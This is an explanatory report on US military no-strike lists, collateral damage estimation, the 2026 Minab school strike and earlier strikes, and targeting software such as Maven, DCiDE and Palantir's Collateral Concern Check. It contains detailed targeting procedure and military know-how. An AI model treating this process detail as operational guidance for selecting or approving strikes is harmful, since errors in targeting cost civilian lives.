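### Approving the list and getting it to units

The regional commander approves the list, although commands delegate this authority differently. Before approval, the staff should consult military lawyers, civil affairs officers, allied liaison officers and a group representing other government agencies.

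Later reviews may cover only additions and deletions, because someone has already verified the original entries. This saves a great deal of work, but an entry can stay the same for years after the site has changed unless someone submits a correction.

Units normally receive the list directly from the database. Staff can also display it as a map layer in command systems, next to imagery and orders to fire. Allied forces and others without database access get copies through websites, email or military messages. The Joint Chiefs warn that delays in sending out changes increase the risk of collateral damage, but leave the timetable to each command.

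Copies also make it harder to tell which version is the latest, which staff need for the final check before an attack. The recommended file name has no date, only the country, an optional category and the abbreviation NSL, as in "AFGHANISTAN, CAT I NSL". The minimum contents of the list are the country code, identification, suffix, record status, function code, name, coordinates and the method used to derive them. A command can add the date of the last review and the outline, but software that receives only the minimum cannot tell a new entry from an old one or measure the distance to the nearest wall.

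### How a school loses protection

If the army moves the children out and fills the classrooms with rockets, the building becomes a lawful target, so the list has to change. Analysts first create a second record with a "hostile" function code alongside the original school record. The command then moves the building from the no-strike list to the joint target list, or to the restricted list if limits apply. It must log when and why it made the change. Unless a higher authority decides otherwise, only the regional commander or a designated representative can change the status of an entry.

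A school is dual-use if the army stores rockets in one wing while children attend classes in another. Analysts keep the school's code and add a written remark about the military use. The command may attack while the remark is in effect. A program that reads only codes would still treat the building as an ordinary school. To apply the rule, it would have to interpret the remark and then check that the command had changed the lists. A hospital needs a further step, because under the First Geneva Convention it loses protection only after a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, has gone unheeded.

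The Joint Chiefs allow two exceptions to the requirement to update the lists first:

- intelligence confirms that the site is serving a military purpose, and the strike is time-sensitive
- troops are in contact with the enemy and taking fire from the site

In these cases, the law of war still applies, but forces may attack before the site appears on the joint target list unless the Secretary of Defense has limited that authority. Software that blocked every match would therefore be stricter than the instruction, and could stop soldiers from firing back at a sniper in a school. But software that accepted "time-sensitive" as sufficient reason to attack would be too lax, since the first exception also requires confirmed military use.

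After 12 months with no sign that the building is returning to its old function, the command should work with the intelligence centre to delete the school record and leave only the military one. The centre should keep the deleted site under review. The Joint Chiefs recommend periodic reviews of the intelligence in the meantime, without setting an interval. If children return in the fourteenth month, a search by function code will no longer find a school there, and the list will protect it only if someone notices and corrects the database.

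The same difficulty arises when a military building becomes a school for the first time. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed such a change in Minab, Iran, in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, and a US strike hit the school in 2026.

### Rules for uncertain sites and old imagery

A program needs a default for incomplete or ambiguous records, and the Joint Chiefs supply one for some cases. Staff must assume that a normally civilian site on a military base has a protected function unless someone has confirmed otherwise. The estimate therefore treats a school on a base as protected, even though everything around it may be a lawful target. Once someone confirms that the building supports a military objective, analysts no longer have to treat it as a collateral object.

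This presumption applies only after someone has recognised that the building might be civilian. If the only record describes the whole compound as a naval facility, software will find nothing to apply the presumption to. An analyst looking at a recent image might notice a playground or a new gate to the street.

Commands may also add a site to the no-strike list before anyone has verified it. The Joint Chiefs consider this prudent when the site is at risk, but commands must then try to identify and locate it as soon as possible. A program that discarded unverified entries to tidy the data would undo this precaution. If the entries are kept, some will be wrong, and staff will have to spend time on false alarms.

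For the damage estimate, commands should use imagery no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander or a formally designated representative may extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change among the civilian objects in the area. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff worded the 90-day limit more strictly, telling commands to "ensure" that imagery met it rather than saying they "should" use such imagery. At that time, no named person had to approve the extension.

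The condition for the extension is ambiguous because "no sign of change" may mean that analysts looked and found no change, or that nobody looked. Software can calculate an image's age from its date, but it could not tell these cases apart without a record of what analysts had examined.

The 90-day and 180-day limits do not set a standard for refreshing the database, according to a footnote. An analyst may therefore have last week's image of a building and a ten-year-old record of its use. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reported that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Databases can contain warnings about old intelligence, but commanders can override them. Commanders did so when approving strikes on Iran in 2026, according to sources quoted by the CNN reporter Zachary Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard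 review of intelligence tied to strike*.

### Errors that the instruction names

The Joint Chiefs tell the DIA to look for errors and inconsistencies in the database, and name four kinds. They do not explain the consequences, but each kind could affect a check.

| Error | How it could affect a check |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate coordinates for a city centre | A site plotted from that point appears in the wrong place |
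| Several numbers or names for one site | Staff correct one record and leave another unchanged |
| A number that does not match the name | Searching by name and by number gives different answers |
| A wrong function code or suffix | A search for schools misses the school, or confuses it with the base |

Software is well suited to finding some of these errors because it could search the whole database for two records with nearly identical coordinates, or for a name that contains "school" next to a code for barracks. Deciding which record is right is harder, because they may describe different buildings, or the same building at different times. Both the DIA and the regional command are supposed to check for these errors.

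### Replacing the database

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs". The DIA is replacing it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (Defense One, 2024) reported that MARS had been available only at certain locations and was about to move to the Pentagon's main secret network, which would give far more people access. The DIA expected MARS to be fully operational in 2026.

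Katherine Bukolt, who runs the MARS programme, gave early 2026 as the target in Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. She told AFCEA, a professional association for defence communications and intelligence, that analysts would then do all their work in MARS and the agency could retire MIDB. But after the Minab strike in February 2026, The Decoder reported that MIDB was still central to targeting and relied heavily on manual input, and that the move to MARS was years behind schedule. It also reported that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the official target database.

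A better database could shorten the time between an analyst's note and a corrected record, especially if it connects those separate sources. It would still lack any school that nobody has reported. It is unclear from public accounts of MARS whether it keeps the 2015 function codes, so the exact searches may have changed even if the basic procedure has not.

### Why a site's absence proves little

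The list would be incomplete even without mistakes, because the agencies search some places more carefully than others. The Joint Chiefs tell them to concentrate first on the areas around existing targets. If there are no target lists and no designated areas of interest, they work through cities by size, starting with the national capital. The town of 30,000 people in the example is in the fifth of six priority groups, and a village is in the last. Coverage may therefore be thinnest where a target appears unexpectedly, and staff have the least time to check those places themselves.

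Coverage differs between countries too. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned commands that the database might have less detail for no-strike lists covering countries outside the main planning priorities.

Sites can also be missing because the command searched only the core codes, the unit has an old copy of the list, or a school's record may have been removed after 12 months of military use. The search result is empty in each of these cases, just as it is when the building really is a barracks.

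A no-strike check can find only the sites on the list, however often it runs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are schools, and the list contains 16 of them. A perfect matching program stops 16 attacks and wrongly clears the other four schools as targets. Running it every hour with the same data produces the same four errors. Repeating the check helps only if the list has changed. Finding the other four schools requires a different source, such as recent imagery, a local map or someone who knows the town.

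Attackers must by law verify the actual building they target, whatever the database contains, so they cannot assume the no-strike list is complete. This duty applied to the war in Iran as customary law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026). The Joint Chiefs also make everyone involved in an attack, from intelligence analysts to weapon operators, responsible for identifying possible no-strike sites near the target before anyone fires.

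## How have these checks failed in real strikes?

A check can fail because the data are wrong, nobody compares the target with the data, the damage estimate leaves people out, or a commander goes ahead despite the result. Software can make sure the comparison takes place, but it can do much less to prevent the other failures.

American strikes on a hospital in Kunduz, a dam at Tabqa, a car in Kabul and a school in Minab went wrong at different steps. The legal scholar Crootof (2026) describes Minab, like Kunduz and Kabul, as a preventable tragedy in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

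### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship opened fire on a hospital that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in northern Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and MSF had sent its coordinates to American and Afghan officials a few days earlier.

US Central Command, which oversaw American operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East, published a redacted investigation of the hospital strike in April 2016. The intended target was an Afghan intelligence building, about 400 metres from the hospital, that the Taliban had seized. The crew had taken off early to answer an emergency call, without the usual briefing or the no-strike data for the area. During the flight, an electronic fault cut the aircraft's email and data links. The crew then moved away to avoid a suspected missile, which made the targeting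 system less accurate, and the coordinates they had been given led them to an open field. They looked for a building that matched the description they had heard over the radio, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew relied on the radio description instead.

About a minute before firing, the crew gave their headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Staff there had the no-strike list and the hospital's coordinates, but nobody noticed that the two locations matched. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes into the attack, but the headquarters staff took roughly another 17 minutes to realize the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

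The data were correct, but the comparison failed. Of the four cases, this one best supports automation, because a program could have compared the coordinates with the list in less than a second. But the program would have found the hospital only if it had checked the place the crew was actually aiming at. A check at the planning stage would have cleared the attack, because the planned target was the intelligence building. With the data links down, someone at Bagram would have had to type in coordinates heard over the radio and then reach the crew within a minute.

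A damage estimate would not have provided a second check. The instruction that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued two months later exempts guns of up to 105 mm, which include the gunship's weapons.

### The Tabqa Dam, 2017

On 26 March 2017, American aircraft bombed the Islamic State-held Tabqa Dam on the Euphrates in Syria. According to the New York Times article *A Dam in Syria Was on a 'No-Strike' List. The U.S. Bombed It Anyway* (2022), the task force that ordered the attack knew the dam was on a no-strike list and had asked engineers at the Defense Intelligence Agency what it could safely hit. The engineers advised against striking the dam because damage could cause a flood that might kill tens of thousands of people downstream.

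The task force used 2,000-pound bombs, including at least one designed to penetrate thick concrete. Workers found one such bomb unexploded several floors down inside a control tower. The strikes knocked out the equipment that controlled the floodgates, and the water behind the dam began to rise. The warring sides agreed to an emergency ceasefire so that engineers could make repairs. According to dam workers, a later coalition strike killed three of the people who had gone to help.

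According to the Times, the task force avoided the normal approval process by treating the attack as an emergency in defence of troops. The military disputed much of this account. Central Command said the bombs had hit towers attached to the dam, and that analysis had shown such strikes were unlikely to damage the dam's structure. It also said the operation had helped return the dam intact to local people. A senior defence official said the strikes were within guidance the campaign's commander had approved.

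The data, the comparison and the technical review all worked here. If the Times is right, the failure was in how the result was used. An automated comparison would have reported a conflict that the task force already knew about. Software could have made the exception harder to use quietly, for example by recording who invoked it and alerting a higher headquarters at once, but it could not have judged from a list whether troops near the dam were in real danger.

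### The Kabul car strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in the courtyard of a family home, killing 10 civilians, seven of them children. Surveillance teams had followed the car for about eight hours because they believed the driver was preparing a bomb attack for Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the suspicious containers he loaded probably held water.

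The Pentagon admitted the error in less than a month. AP (2026) later contrasted that speed with the Pentagon's handling of Minab. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that nobody had broken the law of war. He blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief. He also found that surveillance video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, although he thought this was easy to miss in real time.

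The first failure was therefore in positive identification, which comes before either check. The assessment of civilian risk also failed, because the team did not expect children in the courtyard. A no-strike list check would very likely have found no conflict, since these lists seldom include individual family homes and none included Ahmadi's car.

Software might have helped in other ways. According to the Times, one of the stops that the surveillance teams found suspicious was at the aid organisation's office. Aid organisations' property is in the more sensitive category of no-strike entities, so a program that looked up every stop might have produced evidence against the team's theory, if the office was on the list. A program that searched the video for people might also have spotted the child. Neither is a standard no-strike check of the target, and a team convinced that it was following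 a bomber could have explained away a match on the office. Said recommended assigning people to challenge the working theory before a strike.

### What stood in Minab and who died

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, was a fixed target that planners could examine long before the attack. AP reconstructed its history from satellite images, maps, video and interviews. The school was inside the same walled compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. The school was one of over 30 with the same name for children from families close to the Guard or other state institutions, but it also took local children.

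There was plenty of evidence of the change. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

Saturday 28 February 2026 was a school day and the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m., the school's staff telephoned parents to collect their children. Some families had already come and others were on their way when munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10.45, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

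No complete official list of the dead is public, and the published totals differ:

- Airwars identified 157 people by name: 123 children aged 13 or under and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. It puts the total between 157 and 168, with 95 to 111 injured.
- A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children.
- Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. AP understood this as the total, but Cohen reported it for CNN as 168 children plus 14 adults.
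- Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch.

The Airwars count is the most useful minimum because it is based on names. An exact figure is hard to establish because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, most foreign reporters could not enter the country, and the explosion left many bodies unrecognisable. AP also reported that families feared punishment for speaking to outsiders.

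### What inquiries have found about Minab

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late October 2026, so most of what is known about the American side comes from unnamed officials. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, within two weeks of the strike, an official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. According to Cohen's sources, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had already indicated that it was. The DIA would normally do the third stage, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered one by early July. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

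A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a first report in April, according to members of Congress. Central Command kept it for further examination. The official who spoke to Cohen attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) cites sources who said in October that senior Pentagon officials meant to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest.

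Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but he has not gone further in public. President Trump told reporters in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

Even so, the leaked accounts agree that the main error was target data that still described the school as part of a military base. Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to a press report that Human Rights Watch cited. The analyst's 2019 note about the school never reached the target database. An official told AP that the discovery was not shared widely enough among the agencies and staffs, and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. The Decoder reported that staff had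 reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

The timing suggests that old imagery was only part of the problem. The Decoder, citing the Times, reported that the imagery was seven years old, far beyond the usual 90-day limit. But if the conversion happened more than a decade ago, as AP found, an image from 2019 should already have shown a separate school. Either the image was unclear or the people using it trusted the database label more than the image.

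In addition to the data failure, senior commanders overrode warnings about old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, describes these warnings as repeated prompts in the Pentagon's target development program to verify the intelligence again. Two of CNN's sources said commanders ignored the prompts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

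Other safeguards were weak or missing. It is unclear whether Central Command requested the optional vetting of its intelligence, though one former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. The Pentagon had also cut back its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office set up to reduce harm to civilians. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told AP that the cuts ended its work on updating no-strike lists, which people in the Pentagon knew were out of date. His account explains how a school could remain unlisted, but it does not show that the office would have reviewed sites in Minab in time.

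The most detailed official findings come from the UN mission, a group of independent experts that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022. It reported in September 2026 that the school building was the intended point of impact. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), written for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes passages in which they called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and said the attackers had been reckless.

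The White House and the State Department rejected the report and attacked the Council's credibility, but did not offer a different account of how the missiles hit the school. The mission's conclusion about the aimpoint is compatible with the leaked accounts of a mistake, because planners who believed the building was military would have aimed at it deliberately. How the law applies is still in dispute. The case for recklessness is much stronger if commanders knew their data were unreliable and approved the target anyway than if an analyst's note had gone missing. The Pentagon's unpublished report may contain evidence of what the commanders knew.

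### AI's part in the Minab strike

Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war. The system combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets and ways to attack them. It includes Claude, an Anthropic language model, which Albergotti described as scanning and summarising documents. Defense One (2026) likewise cautioned against treating Claude as a separate system that runs Central Command's operations.

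Early reporting blamed human error rather than AI. In March, former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that analysts had either missed the changes in the images and the public information about the school or failed to enter this information in the database. They said the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while planners would have chosen the Minab compound in advance from a list compiled over decades.

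Bloomberg later reported that Maven had played a larger role. Its sources, who were involved in the internal review, said that military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site.

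The two accounts are consistent, since people left a false label in the database and the software reportedly passed it on as a recommendation. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack, and Pentagon officials say that humans make those decisions. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed this was true of Minab, but he cited no findings from the investigation.

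Several facts that would settle AI's share of the responsibility are still missing:

- whether anyone would have put the site on the first day's list without Maven's recommendation
- whether Claude processed any information about this target
- whether a program compared the building with the no-strike list, and what result it gave
- how long the people who approved the target spent on it, and whether they saw the warning about its age

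At most, the evidence supports the claim that AI helped a bad record move quickly through the process. It does not show that a language model mistook a school for a base.

### Could software have caught the school?

An ordinary no-strike list check would probably have wrongly cleared the target. If the people developing targets did not know of a school, the list they used most likely had no entry for one.

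By CNN's account, an automated check on the age of the data caught the problem but did not stop the attack, which complicates the idea that Minab was purely a data failure. The check might have stopped the attack if a target with an expired record could not move forward until a named person had looked at a new image, but that requirement would have slowed the opening of the war.

Software could also have checked the record against other sources by connecting the analyst's note to the database entry, looking for the school in business listings, or comparing old and new images for walls and gates. According to Albergotti, reviewers who noticed an anomaly in the last day or two before a strike would normally have asked for an automated comparison of images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so at Minab. Running the comparison on every target would not require a person to become suspicious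 first, but it would produce false alarms that somebody has to examine.

Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. That is plausible for a system assigned to look for signs of civilian use and given access to the relevant sources, but much less plausible for one that accepts the database label without checking it. Bloomberg's account suggests that Maven was doing roughly the latter.

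Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database by itself. There are good reasons for this limit, but a flagged error can return in the next search unless a person fixes the original entry.

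### Misidentification and collateral damage

CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy and other government bodies, divides incidents of civilian harm into two kinds in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). In collateral damage, attackers hit a valid target and also harm civilians nearby. In misidentification, they attack civilians or civilian objects that they mistake for military targets.

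The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the terms differently from CNA. They say that misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents, but under CNA's definitions, those incidents would not be collateral damage.

| Strike | Kind of incident in CNA's terms | Step that failed | Likely result of an automated list comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz | Misidentified building | Comparison with the list | Conflict, if the program had the actual aimpoint |
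| Tabqa | Closest to collateral damage | Use of the result | Conflict, which the task force already knew about |
| Kabul | Misidentified person | Identification, then the assessment of civilian risk | No conflict |
| Minab | Misidentified building | Data, then use of the warnings | Probably no conflict |

Three of the four strikes involved misidentification, which is consistent with the Joint Chiefs' remark. These four notorious cases can't confirm it, because investigators and reporters pay most attention to strikes on hospitals and schools. In Hawija and Mosul, the attackers hit their intended targets, but the explosions also killed many people, which was collateral damage as CNA defines it.

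If the remark is right, however, it limits what better damage estimates can achieve. An analyst who thought the Minab school was a purely military building would have had no reason to enter its pupils on the casualty worksheet. More accurate blast radii or population tables would not have corrected that omission.

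## What had software automated before language models?

By 2009, American targeting staff had software that could search the intelligence database for protected sites, show them on a map and help produce a collateral damage estimate. Newer programs connect these functions and draw on more data sources. Analysts still supply much of the information these programs use.

In their 2009 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff required each armed service to provide a standard tool for damage estimates, and authorised two such tools. The Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System (JADOCS) was a general system for coordinating attacks that staff could also use to make estimates. Judging by its name, the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage (FAST-CD) had the narrower purpose of producing estimates quickly. The Joint Chiefs did not describe how either program produced its estimates.

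### Searching for protected sites and showing them on a map

Staff begin a no-strike list by searching the database for certain function codes, which is easy to automate. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff named the Joint Targeting Toolbox and a portal called MORPHEUS as two of the most prominent ways to run this search. By 2015 they described the Toolbox as the "system of record", or official program, for targeting staff, although another program, the National Production Workshop, could run the same searches. These programs return every entry with a matching code, but they cannot correct entries that were coded wrongly.

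In 2009 the Joint Chiefs recommended including the date and time in the list's file name, but by 2015 they had dropped both from the recommended name.

Staff could then open the list as a map layer in JADOCS or in the Global Command and Control System, another program for managing operations. The Joint Chiefs thought the layer particularly useful in dynamic targeting, when there is little time to look things up. But the layer only puts a symbol near the target, and somebody still has to notice it. The headquarters staff at Kunduz had the list but did not notice that the target matched an entry on it.

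JADOCS has been in use for more than 30 years. The U.S. Army has announced a replacement, the Joint Targeting Integrated Command and Coordination Suite (JTIC2S), which will automate the tracking of data that staff used to keep in Excel and PowerPoint files, so a good deal of the work around JADOCS was evidently still manual. It is unclear whether the replacement will arrive. HigherGov's *Joint Targeting Integrated Command and Coordination Suite (JTIC2S)*, a page of compiled budget data, describes JADOCS as nearing obsolescence because of its outdated code, but lists a request of $0.0 million for the new program in fiscal year 2026. The Army may have cancelled the program or moved the money to another budget line.

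### Drawing hazard areas and estimating casualties

The Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool (DCiDE) now does the job that FAST-CD did. According to a 2019 Air Force document quoted by Defense Daily, the joint community had required the use of DCiDE to analyse collateral damage from kinetic weapons, which work by physical force.

DCiDE is part of a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE). DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report on fiscal year 2025 by the Pentagon's operational testing office, lists what an analyst can do with it:

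1. locate and describe the target
2. choose a weapon, using predictions of how likely it is to destroy the target
3. measure the target's coordinates in three dimensions
4. estimate collateral damage with DCiDE, and work out safe distances for friendly troops
5. produce graphics and send them to the right databases

The graphics show the aimpoint and the collateral effects radius to the person who approves the strike, as DOT&E explained in the report's 2022 edition.

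Putting these steps in one program saves staff from copying results between programs, which used to be a large part of the work. A Pentagon official promoting the Maven Smart System recalled people moving data by hand among "eight or nine systems", according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026). Copying by hand introduces mistakes, but it also gives people a chance to notice that something looks wrong. In a connected program, a wrong outline from the first step passes straight into the damage estimate.

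DIEE now exchanges data with MARS, the intended replacement for the intelligence database. It will also work with WARPATH, a web application in development that tracks the preparation of each target and should reduce duplicated effort. Together these programs do much of what the Toolbox once did, although DOT&E does not name any of them as the Toolbox's successor.

The analyst still makes the estimate. US Central Command told Defense Daily that the methodology is neither an algorithm nor a computer program, and that tools such as DCiDE "require direct input from trained analysts". Software can look up the radius for a given bomb and fuze and draw it in the right place, but the analyst has to find civilian buildings missing from the no-strike list, judge what they are made of and decide whether anyone could be living in them.

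The casualty worksheet is also easy to program, because it consists of a few multiplications and a sum. The population densities come from tables that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces for the countries and regions that commands ask for first. A program can insert these figures, but an analyst has to replace them when current intelligence differs. Public descriptions of DCiDE do not show how much of the worksheet it fills in by itself.

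### Why a technical group has to approve the tools

Drawing a circle on a map is easy to program, but the circle is useful only if its radius is right for the weapon. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME), which publishes the tables of radii, must therefore validate any tool that displays or calculates them.

By 2015 the Joint Chiefs had also made the group responsible for accrediting programs that estimate shielding, the protection that walls and other obstacles give to people behind them. Common programs check the line of sight between the explosion and the person. The Joint Chiefs warned that such programs may not accurately model the effects of the weapon and its fuze. For example, if a high wall separates a target from a playground, a program that assumes an explosion at ground level might treat the playground as protected. But if the fuze sets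 off the bomb in the air, fragments can come over the wall.

Tools also have to be updated when the tables or rules change. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs expected new tables at least twice a year. The 2022 updates reduced the margins of error in the radii and added values for weapons that explode near the target or on first contact. After the 2024 instruction came out, the group revised DCiDE to match it and fielded the revision in fiscal year 2025. Until a unit installs such an update, its software may give a wrong answer even when it applies the old rules correctly.

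The group uses full-scale tests to improve the physics behind the tools. In 2025 it detonated bombs deep in the ground and under a two-storey building, and measured the blast, craters and flying debris. The tests address a gap in knowledge about debris that the Joint Chiefs acknowledged in 2015. DOT&E says DCiDE uses methods developed from the test data.

Accreditation covers only the effects of weapons, not the accuracy of the whole estimate. An accredited program will not detect that a population figure is outdated or a no-strike list is incomplete. When Defense Daily asked in 2021 whether DCiDE reduces civilian casualties, the Pentagon had released no information on the question. Larry Lewis, the analyst who had called for checking estimates against real strikes, replied, "we don't really have an answer."

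Some of the data needed to compare predicted civilian casualties with actual ones may now exist. By 2022 the technical group had used automated tools to collect records of tens of thousands of strikes, and in 2025 it connected its archive to mission reports and video from operations in the Middle East and Africa. DOT&E says the purpose is to analyse strikes and validate the tools that match weapons to targets. It does not mention comparing predicted and actual civilian casualties.

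### How poor coordinates make automated results unreliable

Automated estimation tools depend on the plotted positions of no-strike sites, as the Joint Chiefs warned in both versions of the instruction. A small error in a position can reverse the result. If a weapon's radius is 70 metres and a clinic stands 60 metres from the aimpoint, but the database places the clinic 20 metres too far away, the program measures 80 metres and shows no conflict. An error in the other direction may cause a false alarm about a clinic that is out of range.

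The radius includes a margin of error for the weapon and the target but not for the position of the clinic, so the margin does not solve this problem. Rounding up the radius may cover an error of a metre or two in the clinic's position, but not an error of 20 metres.

An analyst looking at an image can see a building 60 metres from the target even if the no-strike list puts it in the wrong place, so the Joint Chiefs tell staff to treat listed coordinates as a starting point and refine the position on imagery. Software that works only from the list skips this step. The problem is worse for sites reported by civilians, who may send a street address instead of coordinates. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs called addresses and general descriptions "of little use" for defining a site's boundaries, so somebody has to find the building and outline it before a program can measure anything.

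### Palantir's Collateral Concern Check

The technology company Palantir, which supplies the main software for Maven, sells a tool called the Collateral Concern Check that searches for civilian sites around a proposed target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reported on a demonstration in June 2025. The user chooses a radius around the target, and the software searches within it for schools, hospitals, housing and other sites of concern. The software always searches the no-strike list, and the user chooses which other datasets to search and how many times to repeat the check during the targeting process.

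This goes further than a map layer because the software makes the comparison and operators have to run it. The software can also check data outside the no-strike list. Palantir's engineers suggested adding mobile phone locations and recent photos or videos from social media and aid groups, because the list can be out of date. At Minab, the Iranian business listings that included the school would have been a useful second dataset.

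The user's settings determine how strongly a clear result indicates that no civilians are nearby. An empty search of six datasets within 500 metres is much better evidence than an empty search of one list within 50 metres. A radius chosen for a small bomb is too short if the crew later switches to a larger bomb. But a very wide search in a city will find protected sites around almost every target. A commander who sees only that a target passed the check would not know which settings the user chose.

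A no-strike list check can report that a school is 80 metres from a target, but an analyst still has to estimate the damage by working out whether the weapon's effects would reach the school and how many people might be inside.

Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a sales brochure, describes the program in which staff manage targets from identification to assessment. Each target is a card that moves across the columns of a board as work proceeds. The customer can set which approvals a sensitive target needs, and the program records every change. According to the brochure, it can also display no-strike entities and warn users about the age of intelligence. Commanders could override such a warning, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike, unless the customer had also required someone's approval.

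Retired general David Deptula told the magazine that he welcomed such tools but doubted they would have removed the main delays he had seen. Planners told him in 2015 that a target in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve. He blamed policy restrictions, such as a demand for certainty that no civilian would be harmed. He also thought the tools would be irrelevant in a war with China, where there would be thousands of targets a day and enemy commanders would be in deep bunkers far from civilians. An anonymous defence official disagreed about the risk to civilians, telling the magazine that moving faster in such a war would put them in much greater danger.

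### Software that looks for signs of civilians

Target Workbench has optional AI that scans sources a database search cannot easily use, such as reports from aid workers, photos, video and social media posts. Palantir says the AI can detect people who are in an area only briefly and whom staff might otherwise miss. A user confirms or rejects each finding, and the program can include confirmed findings in later collateral concern checks. Palantir's engineers stressed that the software informs targeting officers and that a human should make the decision. Neither the magazine nor the brochure gives an error rate for the scanning.

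Having a user confirm the software's findings protects against only some errors. The user can reject a finding if the software mistakes a shadow for a person, but if the software overlooks a family in a courtyard, the user has nothing to confirm and may be reassured by the absence of findings.

Researchers had proposed similar functions before the demonstration. In 2022 CNA suggested software that would watch the area around a target and send an alert when more people appeared, since crews can fixate on the target. It also suggested comparing the image used for a damage estimate with newer images taken for the attack, to check whether the estimate was still valid.

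Athena AI, an Australian system, unusually looks for what forces may not attack. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to recognise non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury. When it detects one of these, it alerts the operator that the person or object is not a permissible target. The designers intended it for situations such as an attack on a vehicle driving through a town, where the people and buildings at risk keep changing. The display also shows the probability of blast damage and the system's confidence in its labels.

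The development team started from difficult scenarios written by a former military lawyer. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers then turned the law and the rules of engagement into a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months. The framework leaves legal and moral responsibility with the humans who decide and calls for training them to know when to trust the system and when to cross-check it.

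A false alarm from this design is safer than one from software that proposes targets, because it warns against an attack. The dangerous error is failing to mark a civilian who shows no sign that the program recognises, so operators would have to avoid treating an unmarked person as a permitted target. Roberson and colleagues, some of whom helped to build the system, give no figures for how often it misses people, and describe independent evaluation as part of the continuing work.

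### Written rules instead of learned patterns

A program like Athena AI learns its categories from examples, so the reasons for a particular label can be hard to inspect. In *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) propose a design in which people write the rules. It is an ontology, a formal catalogue of classes of things (such as a target or an effect), their attributes, the relationships between them, and individual cases.

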